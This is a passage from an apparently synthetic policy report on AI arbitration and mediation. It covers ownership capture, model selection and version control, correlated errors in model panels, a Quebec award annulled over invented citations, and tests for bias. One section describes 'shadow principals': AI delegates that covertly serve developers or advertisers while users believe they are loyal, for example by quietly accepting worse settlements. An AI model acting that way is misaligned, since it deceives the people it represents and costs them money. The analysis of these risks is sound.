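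The evidence in this case is stronger than in the one against the National Arbitration Forum, because an official inquiry confirmed the main facts. The Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, known as the GPDel, obtained the CIA history and had no doubt that it was authentic. The committee found in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it exported weak machines. Federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without establishing who the owners were. Swiss intelligence had kept what it knew from the country's political leaders and later used the weaknesses to read foreign messages itself.

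Switzerland's reputation helped the scheme. The GPDel noted that firms on Swiss soil benefit from the country's image as a neutral state, which gives foreign agencies a reason to use them as cover. Swiss law allows a foreign agency to use a Swiss company to spy on other countries if it works with Swiss intelligence. Experts quoted by Swissinfo disagree about whether the affair broke Switzerland's duties as a neutral state, but the answer made little difference to customers whose messages the CIA was reading.

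The Soviet Union and China suspected Crypto's ties to the West, so they never bought from it, which protected them. The Swiss government did buy from Crypto, but the GPDel believes the government never received weak machines, partly because its experts could inspect them and influence their design. Buying from a domestic supplier wasn't enough by itself. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) describes a Swiss broadcaster's findings that a second Swiss company, Omnisec, sold weakened devices to Swiss federal agencies.

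An AI mediator would be an even better target for secret ownership than a maker of encryption machines. Codebreakers still had to intercept the messages sent using Crypto's machines, whereas parties would give a mediator their reservation values directly. A secret owner could also change the mediator's proposals.

### Intergovernmental bodies, cooperatives and Kleros

An intergovernmental body divides control among many states, and a treaty can protect its staff and records from the country where it sits. This makes it a natural choice for disputes between governments. Its typical failure is deadlock. At the World Trade Organization, appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, need the agreement of all member states, so one state can block them without influencing any judge. The United States did this, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear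 new appeals.

In a cooperative, the users own the platform, as banks own the payment-messaging network SWIFT. No outside investor profits from high fees, and the members can replace the managers. A cooperative works well only if both sides of the typical dispute are members. If banks formed a cooperative to decide disputes with their customers, it would have the same problem as the National Arbitration Forum, and the repeat players would be its official owners.

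Voting rules create a second difficulty. Suppose a cooperative has 100 members and the five largest provide 60% of its income. If votes are allocated by use, those five control it. If each member has one vote, the five have only 5% of the votes but can threaten to leave, which would remove most of the budget. Reserves and long notice periods would weaken that threat, but they would also make it harder for members to leave a bad platform.

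Kleros, a dispute-resolution network that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, tries to operate without an owner. People who want to serve as jurors lock up digital tokens, and the software picks among them at random, with better odds for those who lock up more. Jurors who vote with the majority earn fees, and those who vote against it can lose tokens. A losing party can pay to appeal to a larger jury. The design is attractive because no manager picks the jurors and anyone can inspect the rules.

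The weakness is that a rich party can buy influence. If everyone else votes the other way, a party that secretly controls 30% of the locked tokens has about a 22% chance of a majority on a three-seat jury and 13% on a seven-seat appeal. With 60% of the tokens, its chance is 65% on the first jury and 71% on appeal. Larger juries therefore protect against a buyer with a minority of the tokens but help one with a majority. For a state, buying the tokens might be cheap compared with losing an arms control case.

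Jurors also earn money for predicting how other jurors will decide, which may differ from what the contract requires. They have to see the evidence too. Two companies in a small dispute over online services might accept that, but State B won't show records of its data centres to anonymous token holders.

### Krier's case for having no central mediator

All these candidates put a third party between the sides. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues instead for a world in which AI delegates mostly bargain with each other directly. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

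The argument builds on the work of the economist Ronald Coase. If bargaining cost little, a factory and its neighbours could agree on how much the factory may pollute and what it pays them, and both sides would be better off than under a total ban or no limit. In practice it costs too much to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the deal, so governments impose general rules instead. Krier thinks AI delegates could bring these costs close to zero, because each person's delegate would know their preferences in detail and could bargain with millions of others in an instant.

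In one of Krier's examples, the parents of a child with asthma want fewer diesel trucks on their street. Their delegate sets a price for entering the street, and a delivery truck's delegate compares that price with the cost of a detour. If the price is $5 and the detour costs $3, the truck takes the detour. In an emergency, the residents' delegates can drop the price to zero.

This arrangement helps guard against capture because there is no single platform to buy. A compromised delegate harms its own user, while a compromised mediator can harm everybody. Krier also expects competition to keep delegates loyal, because switching would be very easy and users would quickly spot and abandon a delegate that served someone else. For people who can't afford a good delegate, Krier suggests public support along the lines of vouchers or public defenders.

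Delegates who bargain directly may also lose less than it seems, since Fey and Ramsay's result implies that in some disputes a mediator with no information of its own adds nothing to direct talks. But where a mediator does help, as in the model by Hörner and colleagues, they lose that benefit.

Central institutions reappear in Krier's own examples. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, one of them could hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes a bargaining club whose software collects each owner's minimum price and makes the developer a single offer. Somebody has to own and run that software, which holds every owner's minimum.

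An owner whose minimum sets the price can gain by exaggerating it, although Krier says that exaggerating wouldn't pay because all the owners receive a common price. Suppose three owners would accept $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, and the club charges the highest figure for each house. If the third owner claims to need $80,000 and the developer can afford it, all three get $80,000. The risk for the third owner is that the developer refuses the higher price and nobody sells. A different pricing rule could reduce the temptation to exaggerate, but the parties would then have to trust whoever wrote the rule.

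Krier also keeps the state as a "framework guarantor" that protects basic rights and runs courts to enforce the deals. So the proposal removes the mediator but keeps something like an arbitrator. It fits State A and State B badly, because no court has authority over them. Krier acknowledges a version of this problem, that a government can break its promises when nobody outside it can enforce them. Krier's remedy is to make deals public so that cheating hurts a government politically, which is hard to do when the deal concerns secret data centres.

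The main objection is to the delegates themselves. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "shadow principals", the developers, platforms or advertisers whose interests an AI agent serves while its user believes it is loyal. They say a shadow principal can influence the agent through its training, its goals or the information it receives. They expect advertisers to move money from websites to AI development as people stop visiting the sites themselves. They also worry that rich users will buy better delegates and win more of the bargains.

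Stocker and Lehr don't discuss Krier's essay, but their argument challenges a premise the essay depends on, that users can tell when a delegate is disloyal. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often delegates act against their users. A user can easily notice when a delegate books the wrong flight, but it is much harder to notice when one settles for $9,800 and $10,000 was available, because the user never sees the better deal. Switching is also harder if the old delegate has spent years learning its user's preferences. The competition Krier describes would probably weed out incompetent delegates faster than subtly disloyal ones.

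A large number of delegates can also seem safer than it is. If millions of them run on models from three developers, there are only three companies to capture. The worst case is a bargain in which both delegates come from the same developer, which could then favour a third party at the expense of both sides. Great powers can avoid this by training their own delegates, but smaller states would usually have to rent theirs, so a jointly controlled mediator may be safer for them.

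### What rival states can learn from the Iran-US Claims Tribunal

In January 1981, Iran and the United States agreed to create a joint tribunal as part of the settlement that ended the Tehran hostage crisis. They had broken off diplomatic relations, and neither would have accepted the other's courts. The tribunal sits in The Hague and has resolved more than 3,900 cases, most brought by American companies and individuals.

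Each government appoints three of the nine members, and those six choose the other three, including the president. If they can't agree, an outside appointing authority chooses. If the governments can't agree on who that authority should be, the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague, names one. Most cases go to a panel of three, with one member appointed by each government and one from a third country. The panel decides by majority, so the third-country member often has the deciding vote.

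This design allows members to sympathize with a side. It gives each government a member who understands its position and can see whether the others are following the rules. This fits the finding in *Leanings and Dealings* that ties to both sides can help a mediator.

The outside authority matters because either side may gain from delay. In 1982 Iran tried to remove a Swedish member, Nils Mangård, but the appointing authority rejected the challenge. Two years later, two Iranian members physically attacked him, and the tribunal suspended its work for months. Hearings resumed after Iran eventually replaced the two members. An ordinary arbitration company might not have survived either episode.

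A platform for State A and State B could copy much of this:

| Problem | Iran-US Claims Tribunal | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Each government names a third of the members, who choose the rest | Each state names a third of the platform's board, which fills the remaining seats the same way |
| Deadlock | An outside authority makes the missing appointments | The same, with a short deadline written into the treaty |
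| Removal | The outside authority rules on challenges to members | The authority also rules on challenges to the operator and developer |
| Funding | The governments split the costs equally | Each state pays half, several years in advance |
| Enforcement | A security account in the Netherlands, set up with $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets, pays awards to Americans | Both states leave deposits with a third party |

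Paying in advance prevents a state from using the threat of withholding funds as leverage. If the platform costs $10 million a year, two states could each deposit $25 million to cover five years. Either could still refuse to renew, but during those five years it couldn't cut off funding for a case it expected to lose.

The enforcement model transfers less well. Iran's money was already frozen abroad, and most claimants wanted money. Taking State B's deposit can punish it for an illegal training run, but can't delete the resulting model. The account also secured payments only from Iran, whereas two states of similar strength would probably insist that both pay in.

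An AI platform needs some protections that nine arbitrators didn't. Arbitrators can see one another deliberate, but a board can't see what a model or its host is doing just by meeting. Each state therefore needs its own technical staff inside the operator, with equal access to the instructions, logs and computers. The treaty should also bar the host country from searching the platform's premises or ordering its staff to cooperate in secret. The host could still break this promise, which is a reason not to choose a close ally of either state as host.

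For rival states, a joint body of this kind looks better than the other candidates, mainly because neither side has to trust a single owner. It would be far too expensive for two companies arguing over a delivery, but a commercial or non-profit platform is good enough for them if both can refuse it in practice and neither provides much of its income.

### How to check an owner

The failures of the National Arbitration Forum, New Era and Crypto AG suggest the following checks, which a party should make before it agrees to a platform. The agreement should require the operator to answer truthfully.

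1. **Trace the beneficial owners.** These are the people or governments that ultimately control the company or profit from it, whatever names appear in the register. The search has to cover the operator, the developer and any contractor that does the real work. At the Forum, the investment was in Forthright, so checking only the company that retained the arbitrators would have missed it. The next step is to list what else those owners hold, because the alleged link to debt collection ran through a second investment. Loans, options to buy shares and rights to board seats count too.

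2. **Break down income by client.** Affiliated companies should count as one client, and the operator should also group cases by the law firm that filed them. The Forum served many banks, but two law firms filed 58% of its consumer debt claims in 2006. There is no safe percentage for all platforms. If a platform earns $10 million and has fixed costs of $9 million, losing a client that pays $1.5 million turns its profit into a loss. A platform with large reserves could lose the same client without much trouble.

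3. **List the powers to appoint and remove.** The list should name who can replace the board, the chief executive, the technical staff and any human reviewers, and who decides if the appointing parties disagree. It should include informal powers. An operator that never dismisses an arbitrator can still stop sending that person cases, as a former judge said the Forum did.

4. **Read the law of the host state.** The owner, the operator and the computers may be in three countries, and each government may have some power over the platform. Lawyers independent of the operator should say whether any of them can demand data, order changes, forbid the staff to tell the parties, or cut off a user. They should also look for laws that permit secret cooperation, as Swiss law did.

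5. **Repeat the checks when something changes.** By 2007 the Forum's name was already in a huge number of consumer contracts, and the people bound by them had no say when new investors arrived. The parties should get notice of any change of ownership, major client or host, and a right to leave without penalty before it takes effect.

Crypto AG would have done well on the second check, because it sold to more than 120 countries. It would have failed the first only if the buyer treated an untraceable owner as a reason to refuse, since even the Swiss police couldn't find out who was behind the bearer shares. A party that can't identify a platform's owners should therefore refuse the platform without waiting for proof that they are hostile.

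## Choosing which AI model decides, and who may change it

Even an operator with no conflicts of interest has to pick a model, and two models can decide the same case differently. Human arbitration has the same problem, and choosing the arbitrator is often a party's most important decision. Some of the best evidence on how the choice of arbitrator goes wrong comes from disputes between American investors and their brokers.

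### How informed firms get friendlier arbitrators

*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) covers about 4,700 cases that consumers brought against financial advisers between 1998 and 2019. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, runs these arbitrations. Under its 2007 rules, it drew ten arbitrators at random for each seat. Each side could strike up to four and ranked the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking got the case.

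An arbitrator who is one standard deviation friendlier to the industry than average awards 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, which is $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000. Brokerage firms reportedly keep private "strike lists" of arbitrators they want to avoid, while most customers go through arbitration once and know little about the arbitrators on the list. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be picked from the list than those who gave above-average ones, an advantage they wouldn't have if both sides were equally good at striking names.

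Suppose the ten arbitrators on a list would award 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the claim, an average of 55%. If the firm knows how much each would award and strikes the four most generous, while the customer doesn't know and strikes four at random, the expected award falls to 35%. If the customer also knew and struck the four least generous, only the arbitrators who would award 50% and 60% would be left, and the average would return to 55%.

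Arbitrators earn a fee only when they get a case, and only the firms can recognise and strike the ones they dislike. Each arbitrator therefore gains by being slightly less generous to customers than the others are, and the whole pool shifts towards the firms. If arbitrators cared only about money, this would continue until all of them were as friendly to the firms as possible. In the model that Egan and colleagues use, the arbitrators' sense of fairness limits the shift. A customer who hires a specialist lawyer can avoid the worst names on the list but still has to choose from a pool that has shifted towards the firms.

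In actual awards, customers receive an average of 53% of what they claim. Egan and colleagues estimate that they would receive 61%, or about $60,000 more per case, if neither side had a say in the selection. This estimate depends on a model of what arbitrators would award if they didn't have to compete for work. About 60% of the difference comes from firms being better at striking arbitrators, and 40% from the pool of arbitrators leaning in the firms' favor. Before 2007 the parties could strike as many names as they liked. The effect of the firms' advantage fell by more than half after FINRA set the limit of four, which supports this explanation.

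In the model, some obvious remedies make things worse. Raising the number of strikes from four to six lowers the average award by about 6 percentage points, and so does doubling the arbitrators' fees. Both changes strengthen arbitrators' incentive to please the better-informed side. When both sides are well informed, strikes work as intended. The average award is then about 60%, and extreme awards are much rarer.

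The developer or operator of an AI model may want the fees from disputes, even though the model itself gains nothing from them. A company can also learn much more about a model than about a person. It can run several models on thousands of its own old disputes, see which one favours it most, and name that one in its contracts. A customer with a single dispute can't do this. When a company deals with consumers, an independent body should therefore choose the model, rather than the company or an operator that needs the company's business.

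### The Kleros experiment

Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports a test of how much the choice of model matters. Its authors all work for or help run Kleros, the dispute-resolution network with token-holding jurors. They had ChatGPT 5.5 and two successive versions of Claude Opus decide the same 99 real disputes between Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, and its customers over unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and contested charges. All three models received the same instructions, along with the decision rules that Kleros had given its human jurors.

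| Model | Customer wins | Company wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

ChatGPT 5.5 produced three customer wins and Opus 4.7 produced 14. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The article doesn't say how many wins the two models had in common, but even with no overlap, two models with the same leaning would produce a gap this lopsided only about 1.3% of the time, and any overlap would make it less likely. According to the article, Opus 4.7 came closer to the human jurors' results.

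Opus 4.8 reached the same result as Opus 4.7 in 88 cases and a different one in 11. Ten of those 11 changes favoured the company and one favoured the customer. If the two versions had the same leaning, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1, in either direction, would be 2 × (1 + 11) / 2,048, or about 0.012 (an exact sign test). Chance is therefore a poor explanation here too.

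Judging by the models' reasoning, a better explanation is that Opus 4.8 was stricter about making customers prove their claims from the documents and that it read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour. One customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 found a strong case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer hadn't proved Lemon was at fault.

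Nobody established the right answer in the 99 cases, so the experiment measures a shift in leaning, not a change in accuracy. Agreement with Kleros jurors doesn't show which answers were right either, since jurors earn money by voting with the majority. The newer version's results aren't necessarily worse. Claimants usually have to prove their case, and the Wolters Kluwer article describes the newer version as more consistent. But some laws reverse the burden. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, for example, generally makes the bank prove that a customer authorised a disputed transfer.

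The sample is only 11 changes from one company. With so few, the true share that favours the company could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to almost 100%. The authors also have a commercial interest in their conclusion that large panels chosen at random are the answer, because Kleros sells dispute resolution by randomly chosen panels. Federico Ast founded Kleros and runs it, William George directs its research, and Robert Dean sits on its supervisory board. They made their data available, so readers can check the counts.

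Much of the difference between the two versions seems to come from questions the rules left open. The parties can answer these themselves by writing down who has to prove what, how strong the proof must be, and how to read an ambiguous term. This takes little effort and makes a new version less likely to change the outcome.

### Freezing a version and testing its replacement

A contract may last ten years, but a model version seldom stays current for more than a few months. A clause that names only "Claude" or "ChatGPT" lets the developer change the decision-maker. The agreement should name an exact version and freeze everything else that affects the result, including the instructions, the randomness settings, and the sources and tools the model may use. The parties also need proof that the frozen version was used, which is a separate technical problem.

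Freezing a model version has drawbacks. The version keeps its mistakes, and the law may change after its training ends. If the version favours one side, that side keeps the advantage until the freeze ends. An operator that rents a model on the developer's servers can use a version only while the developer offers it. Holding a copy avoids this problem, but requires either a model whose weights are public or a developer willing to license a private copy.

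No version should change in the middle of a case. Between cases, the right procedure depends on what is changing:

| Change | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Security fix that doesn't touch the model or its instructions | The operator makes it at once and tells both sides |
| New instructions, settings or sources | Notice, a re-test and a chance to object before the change takes effect |
| New model version | The same, and only for disputes that begin after the change |
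| Developer withdraws the version | The parties move to a backup they have already tested, or to a human arbitrator |

A re-test runs the old and new versions on the same set of closed cases. The overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of how the update affects each side. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 agreed 89% of the time, but ten of the 14 customers who won under 4.7 lost under 4.8. At that rate, a company with 10,000 similar disputes a year would win about 900 more of them after the update. The operator should therefore report how many results changed and whom each change favoured.

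Someone should also read the changed cases, as the Kleros team did, because the counts don't show whether a change is an improvement or a new bias. A set of 99 cases is small for this purpose. Even if the 11 changes had split 9 to 2, the sign test would have given a p-value of 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The next section covers how many cases a test needs.

Notice of a model update is useful only if the parties can act on it. Two companies of similar size can agree that either may keep the old version until the new one has passed the re-test. A consumer won't read a notice about model versions, so the independent body that chose the model should also approve updates.

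### Why a panel of models helps less than it seems

Large arbitrations often use three arbitrators instead of one, and AI models are cheap enough to use in panels of any size. Suppose three models each decide wrongly 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.6%) or all three are (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%), for a total of 10.4%. That is about half the error rate of a single model. With nine such models, the majority would be wrong about 2% of the time.

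But if the three models always make the same mistakes, the panel is wrong 20% of the time, just as a single model would be. Real panels fall between these two cases, and the evidence suggests they get much less than the full benefit of the extra votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers. Each had to judge, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member.

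Kohli also calculated how many independent votes the nine-model panel was equivalent to. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. For *k* models with average correlation *r*, the effective number of votes is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which here is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation would keep the total below 2.6, however many were added. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. Kohli's figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so people also share errors, but less than the models do.

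If the three models each err 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.391, their majority would be wrong about 14% of the time. This estimate makes the simplifying assumption that the models either all give the same answer or err independently.

Kohli's models are now old, and the questions were not legal disputes. People also disagree about many of the questions, so some of the "errors" are really minority opinions. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in law. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

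Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were more accurate, came from the same developer, or shared a base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that their errors were still correlated, even when the researchers switched to the vendors' more advanced models.

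A panel can also inherit the bias of whoever picks its members. In a three-member panel, a majority vote follows the member in the middle rather than averaging the members' leanings. Going by the Kleros results, a panel of ChatGPT 5.5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 would have ruled for the customer in between four and seven of the 99 cases, compared with 14 for Opus 4.7 alone. The two Opus models both ruled for the customer in four cases, and ChatGPT's vote could have added at most three more. A company that likes strict readings of the burden of proof could get them by filling two of the three seats with strict models, and the result would look more legitimate than a single model's decision.

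Panels still have two good uses. One is to make the decision-maker harder to predict. If the operator draws three models at random from an approved list after the parties file their submissions, neither side can tailor its arguments to a particular model. The list should include models from several developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's is less likely to decide the case.

The other use of a panel is to find the cases that need a person. In Kohli's main test, the nine models were unanimous on 319 questions and right on 91% of them. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a sensible trigger for human review. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, so reviewers should also sample the unanimous cases. The best-tested single model will often decide as well as a panel.

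### When the delegates and the mediator run on one model

Shared errors are more dangerous when all sides of a negotiation use the same model. Suppose State A's delegate, State B's delegate and the mediator each have a 20% chance of misreading a clause about what counts as one training run. If their errors are independent, all three misread it only 0.8% of the time, so at least one will probably raise the problem. If all three use one model and always make the same errors, they misread it together 20% of the time, and nobody notices. An arbitrator built on the same model could later repeat the misreading and treat it as what both states meant.

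A party whose delegate runs on the mediator's model can also use it to rehearse, trying hundreds of versions of an argument to see which is most persuasive. If the mediator's version is disclosed, both parties can rehearse, but the richer one can afford to do so more. Disclosing the version and giving both sides the same access to a test copy is still better than secrecy, because the party with better contacts may find out the version anyway.

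The simplest precaution is to use two delegates and a mediator from three different developers, and an arbitrator from a fourth if possible. This won't make their errors independent, as Kohli's panel shows, so a person on each side should still read the final text. Before signing, the parties can also ask each delegate separately how the agreement would apply to a dozen invented disputes. If the delegates give different answers about a dispute, the clause that covers it needs redrafting.

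### The award that a Quebec court annulled

A party needs some way to object if it suspects that the wrong model decided its case, or that a model decided when a person should have. One example is a Canadian court case decided in April 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the ruling as apparently the first in which a state court set aside an award drafted by AI.

The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned an arbitration in which a care provider claimed C$1,225,000 from a public health authority. The contract gave the provider 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, and the authority said the notice came years too late. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, agreed and dismissed the claim. His award relied on five sources that did not exist: a scholarly article, three court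 decisions and an earlier arbitration award.

The court's route to annulling the award was narrow:

1. A Quebec court can't set aside an award because the arbitrator got the law wrong, even badly wrong.
2. The use of AI isn't on the list of grounds for annulment either.
3. A serious failure to follow the procedure the parties agreed to is on the list, and the parties had agreed that an arbitrator of their choice would decide.
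4. The duty to give reasons and the secrecy of deliberations both imply that the arbitrator can't hand the decision to anyone else, person or machine.
5. The invented sources were the only authorities behind the arbitrator's own reasoning, so the court concluded that the arbitrator had delegated the decision and failed to check the result.

The health authority argued that the court needed expert evidence before it could find that the arbitrator had used AI. The court disagreed and decided on the balance of probabilities. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

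The arbitrator, Jeanniot, gave a different account to a trade publication, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*. Jeanniot said that the reasoning was the arbitrator's own, and that a legal AI tool had only added supporting authorities afterwards, which Jeanniot didn't check. If so, AI didn't decide the case, though the award was still unreliable. The court inferred what had happened from the text of the award, which is the only evidence most parties will have.

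The Quebec Superior Court said in its ruling that minor use of AI, or use on a less important issue, might lead to a different outcome. The law firm Gowling WLG reads the ruling as allowing an award to stand if the breach couldn't reasonably have affected the result.

This limits the case's value as a safeguard. The losing side won its challenge because the AI's mistakes were easy to look up. Law360 asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such obvious errors, which will become rarer as models invent fewer sources. An arbitrator who adopted a well-written AI draft without thinking would leave no trace. Parties therefore need rules that require disclosure of the model, its exact version, its instructions, the tasks it performed and what the human changed.

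Consent probably makes a large difference, since the Quebec ruling depended on the procedure the parties had chosen. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) describes a South African case in which Milo, then a trainee, wrote the first draft of an award under an arbitrator's direction. The losing company claimed that the arbitrator had delegated the decision, but the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that Milo could do substantive work. An AI isn't a trainee, but by the same logic an award is more likely to survive a challenge if the parties agreed in writing to an AI draft and a human actually directed and reviewed it.

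The parties' consent can't fix every legal problem. Mayer Brown notes that French law allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator. In England, a party that challenges an award for serious irregularity has to show that the irregularity caused substantial injustice. The party may also lose the right to object if it could have found the problem earlier with reasonable diligence.

### Enforcement in the United States and the EU AI Act

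In the United States, the main question is whether a decision made entirely by AI is an arbitration award. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes courts enforce awards with very little review. David Evans argues in *The Silicon Arbiter* (The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law, 2026) that the Act doesn't cover an AI's decision, even if both parties agreed to be bound by it. Evans argues mainly that "arbitrator" meant a human being in 1925, and that only Congress can change what the Act covers.

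Evans also points to a gap in the safeguards. The Act lets a court cancel an award for corruption, fraud, misconduct or "evident partiality", all of which describe a person behaving badly. A court cancelled the Monster Energy award because the arbitrator owned part of the company running the case. A model can't own anything, so a court applying the same test to a model might find no grounds to cancel its award, however biased its results were.

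Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, also reads the Act as covering only decisions by a "person", but draws a different conclusion. If federal law doesn't apply, each US state can decide for itself whether to allow AI arbitration. A company could then enforce AI awards in some states but not in others.

Evans acknowledges that the law professor Imre Szalai disagrees with this reading, giving more weight to the Act's purpose and to the parties' freedom to design their own procedure. US courts haven't settled the matter. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer alleged that a human arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the case. The evidence was thin. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) points out that part of it was ChatGPT's own opinion that the award was probably AI-generated. The court never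 reached the issue. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the court dismissed the case in December 2025 because the dispute raised no federal question and fell short of the $75,000 that federal courts otherwise require.

Awards from the AAA's system, which a human reviews and signs, are more likely to be enforceable. Evans calls such hybrids a closer question. For now, a business that needs an enforceable award should have a human make the final decision, with enough time and information to reject the draft. The contract should also name a human arbitrator as a fallback in case a court refuses to recognise the AI's role.

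The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system instead of the award. Annex III classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judges interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, or if it is used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. The Act's recitals limit the dispute-resolution category to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. An AI arbitrator clearly falls within this category, but an AI mediator that only suggests terms is harder to classify. Purely administrative tools, such as software that anonymises documents, are not covered.

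Providers of high-risk systems must document how the systems work, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and reassess a system after a substantial modification. Reassessment could give parties some protection against careless updates, although the provider usually does it itself. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems of this kind. Until then, parties in Europe have to get the same protections by contract.

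### What carries over to State A and State B

Almost none of this law would help two rival states, because no domestic court can compel them. The EU AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The treaty therefore has to create the right to challenge the model. The outside authority that rules on challenges to the operator could also hear complaints that the wrong version ran, that the operator changed the instructions without notice, or that a re-test showed a shift towards one side.

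The research on selection applies better to AI models. Egan and colleagues don't study disputes between states, but they consider it reasonable to assume that states are equally well informed about human arbitrators. If so, letting each state strike the candidates it distrusts should work well. But this assumption can fail for AI models. If a company in State A trained one of the candidate models, State A may know things about it that State B can't find out. Each state would probably strike every model from the other's territory, and if the two states lead the world in AI, only weaker models would remain.

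One way around this is a panel with a model from each state and a human chair from a third country, who decides when the models disagree. If each model simply favoured its own state, the chair would decide every contested case, much as the third-country members often did at the Iran-US Claims Tribunal. Agreement between the models carries some weight because their developers have opposite interests. But both models could still make the same mistake without being biased, so the chair should have the power to overrule them.

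Each state should hold a copy of the frozen models, and neither should be able to impose an update on the other. But this veto would let a state that benefits from an outdated model keep it forever, so the treaty could give each version an expiry date, perhaps two years after approval. If the states haven't agreed on a replacement by then, human arbitrators would take over until they do.

The burden of proof may matter more than any of these choices. If State A claims that State B split a large training run in two, State B will hold nearly all the records. An arbitrator that read the rules as strictly as Opus 4.8 did in the Lemon cases might dismiss the complaint for lack of proof, which would make the cap almost unenforceable. An arbitrator that believed accusations too readily would let State A harass State B with weak ones. The states should settle this in the treaty, for example by requiring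 State A to show reasonable grounds for suspicion and State B to then produce its computing logs. If State B refuses, the arbitrator could treat the refusal as evidence against it.

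## Testing the results for bias

An AI arbitrator may still favour one state even if the treaty names the model, its version and the burden of proof. Its awards alone won't show this. A better test is to swap the parties, keep everything else in the case the same, and see whether the result changes.

### The party-swap test

A tester whom neither state employs can run the test on an AI arbitrator as follows:

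1. Write a set of disputes like those the arbitrator will hear. Most should be close, because a slight lean changes the result only when the two sides' cases are about equally strong.
2. Make a second version of each dispute with the parties exchanged. If State A accuses State B of splitting a training run in one version, State B accuses State A in the other, on the same facts. Any treaty term that applies to only one state has to move with the names.
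3. Have the arbitrator decide both versions. If the accuser wins both, or the accused wins both, the names made no difference. If State A wins both, the result changed in State A's favour.
4. Exchange the order of the submissions and their languages, each separately and then together with the names.
5. Submit some cases twice without changing anything. A model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, and this step shows how often it does.

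Random variation should produce as many changes in State A's favour as in State B's. The number of changes measures inconsistency, and the split between the two states measures bias. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) made the same distinction in *LLMs on Trial*. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal cases, altered one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, and had 16 models pass sentence. On average, the sentence changed in roughly 15% to 18% of cases. Of the 15 models in the main analysis, 14 showed more biases than chance would explain. Models with less consistent output showed fewer biases, probably because random variation hid them, so turning up a model's randomness setting does not remove bias.

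Hu and colleagues left out details that the law makes relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They also adjusted for the number of details they tested. Someone who checks 20 unrelated details at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The tester should therefore name the main comparisons in advance and repeat any surprising result on new cases.

### How many cases the test needs

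Suppose the tester runs 1,000 pairs. In 850 of them, the names make no difference. In the other 150, State A wins both versions 95 times and State B does so 55 times. If the arbitrator favored neither state, a split this uneven would occur less than 0.2% of the time. State A wins 1,040 of the 2,000 decisions, or 52%.

Testers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real lean (80% power). If a share *p* of the changed results favours one state, the number of changed results they need is about

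((0.98 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5))²

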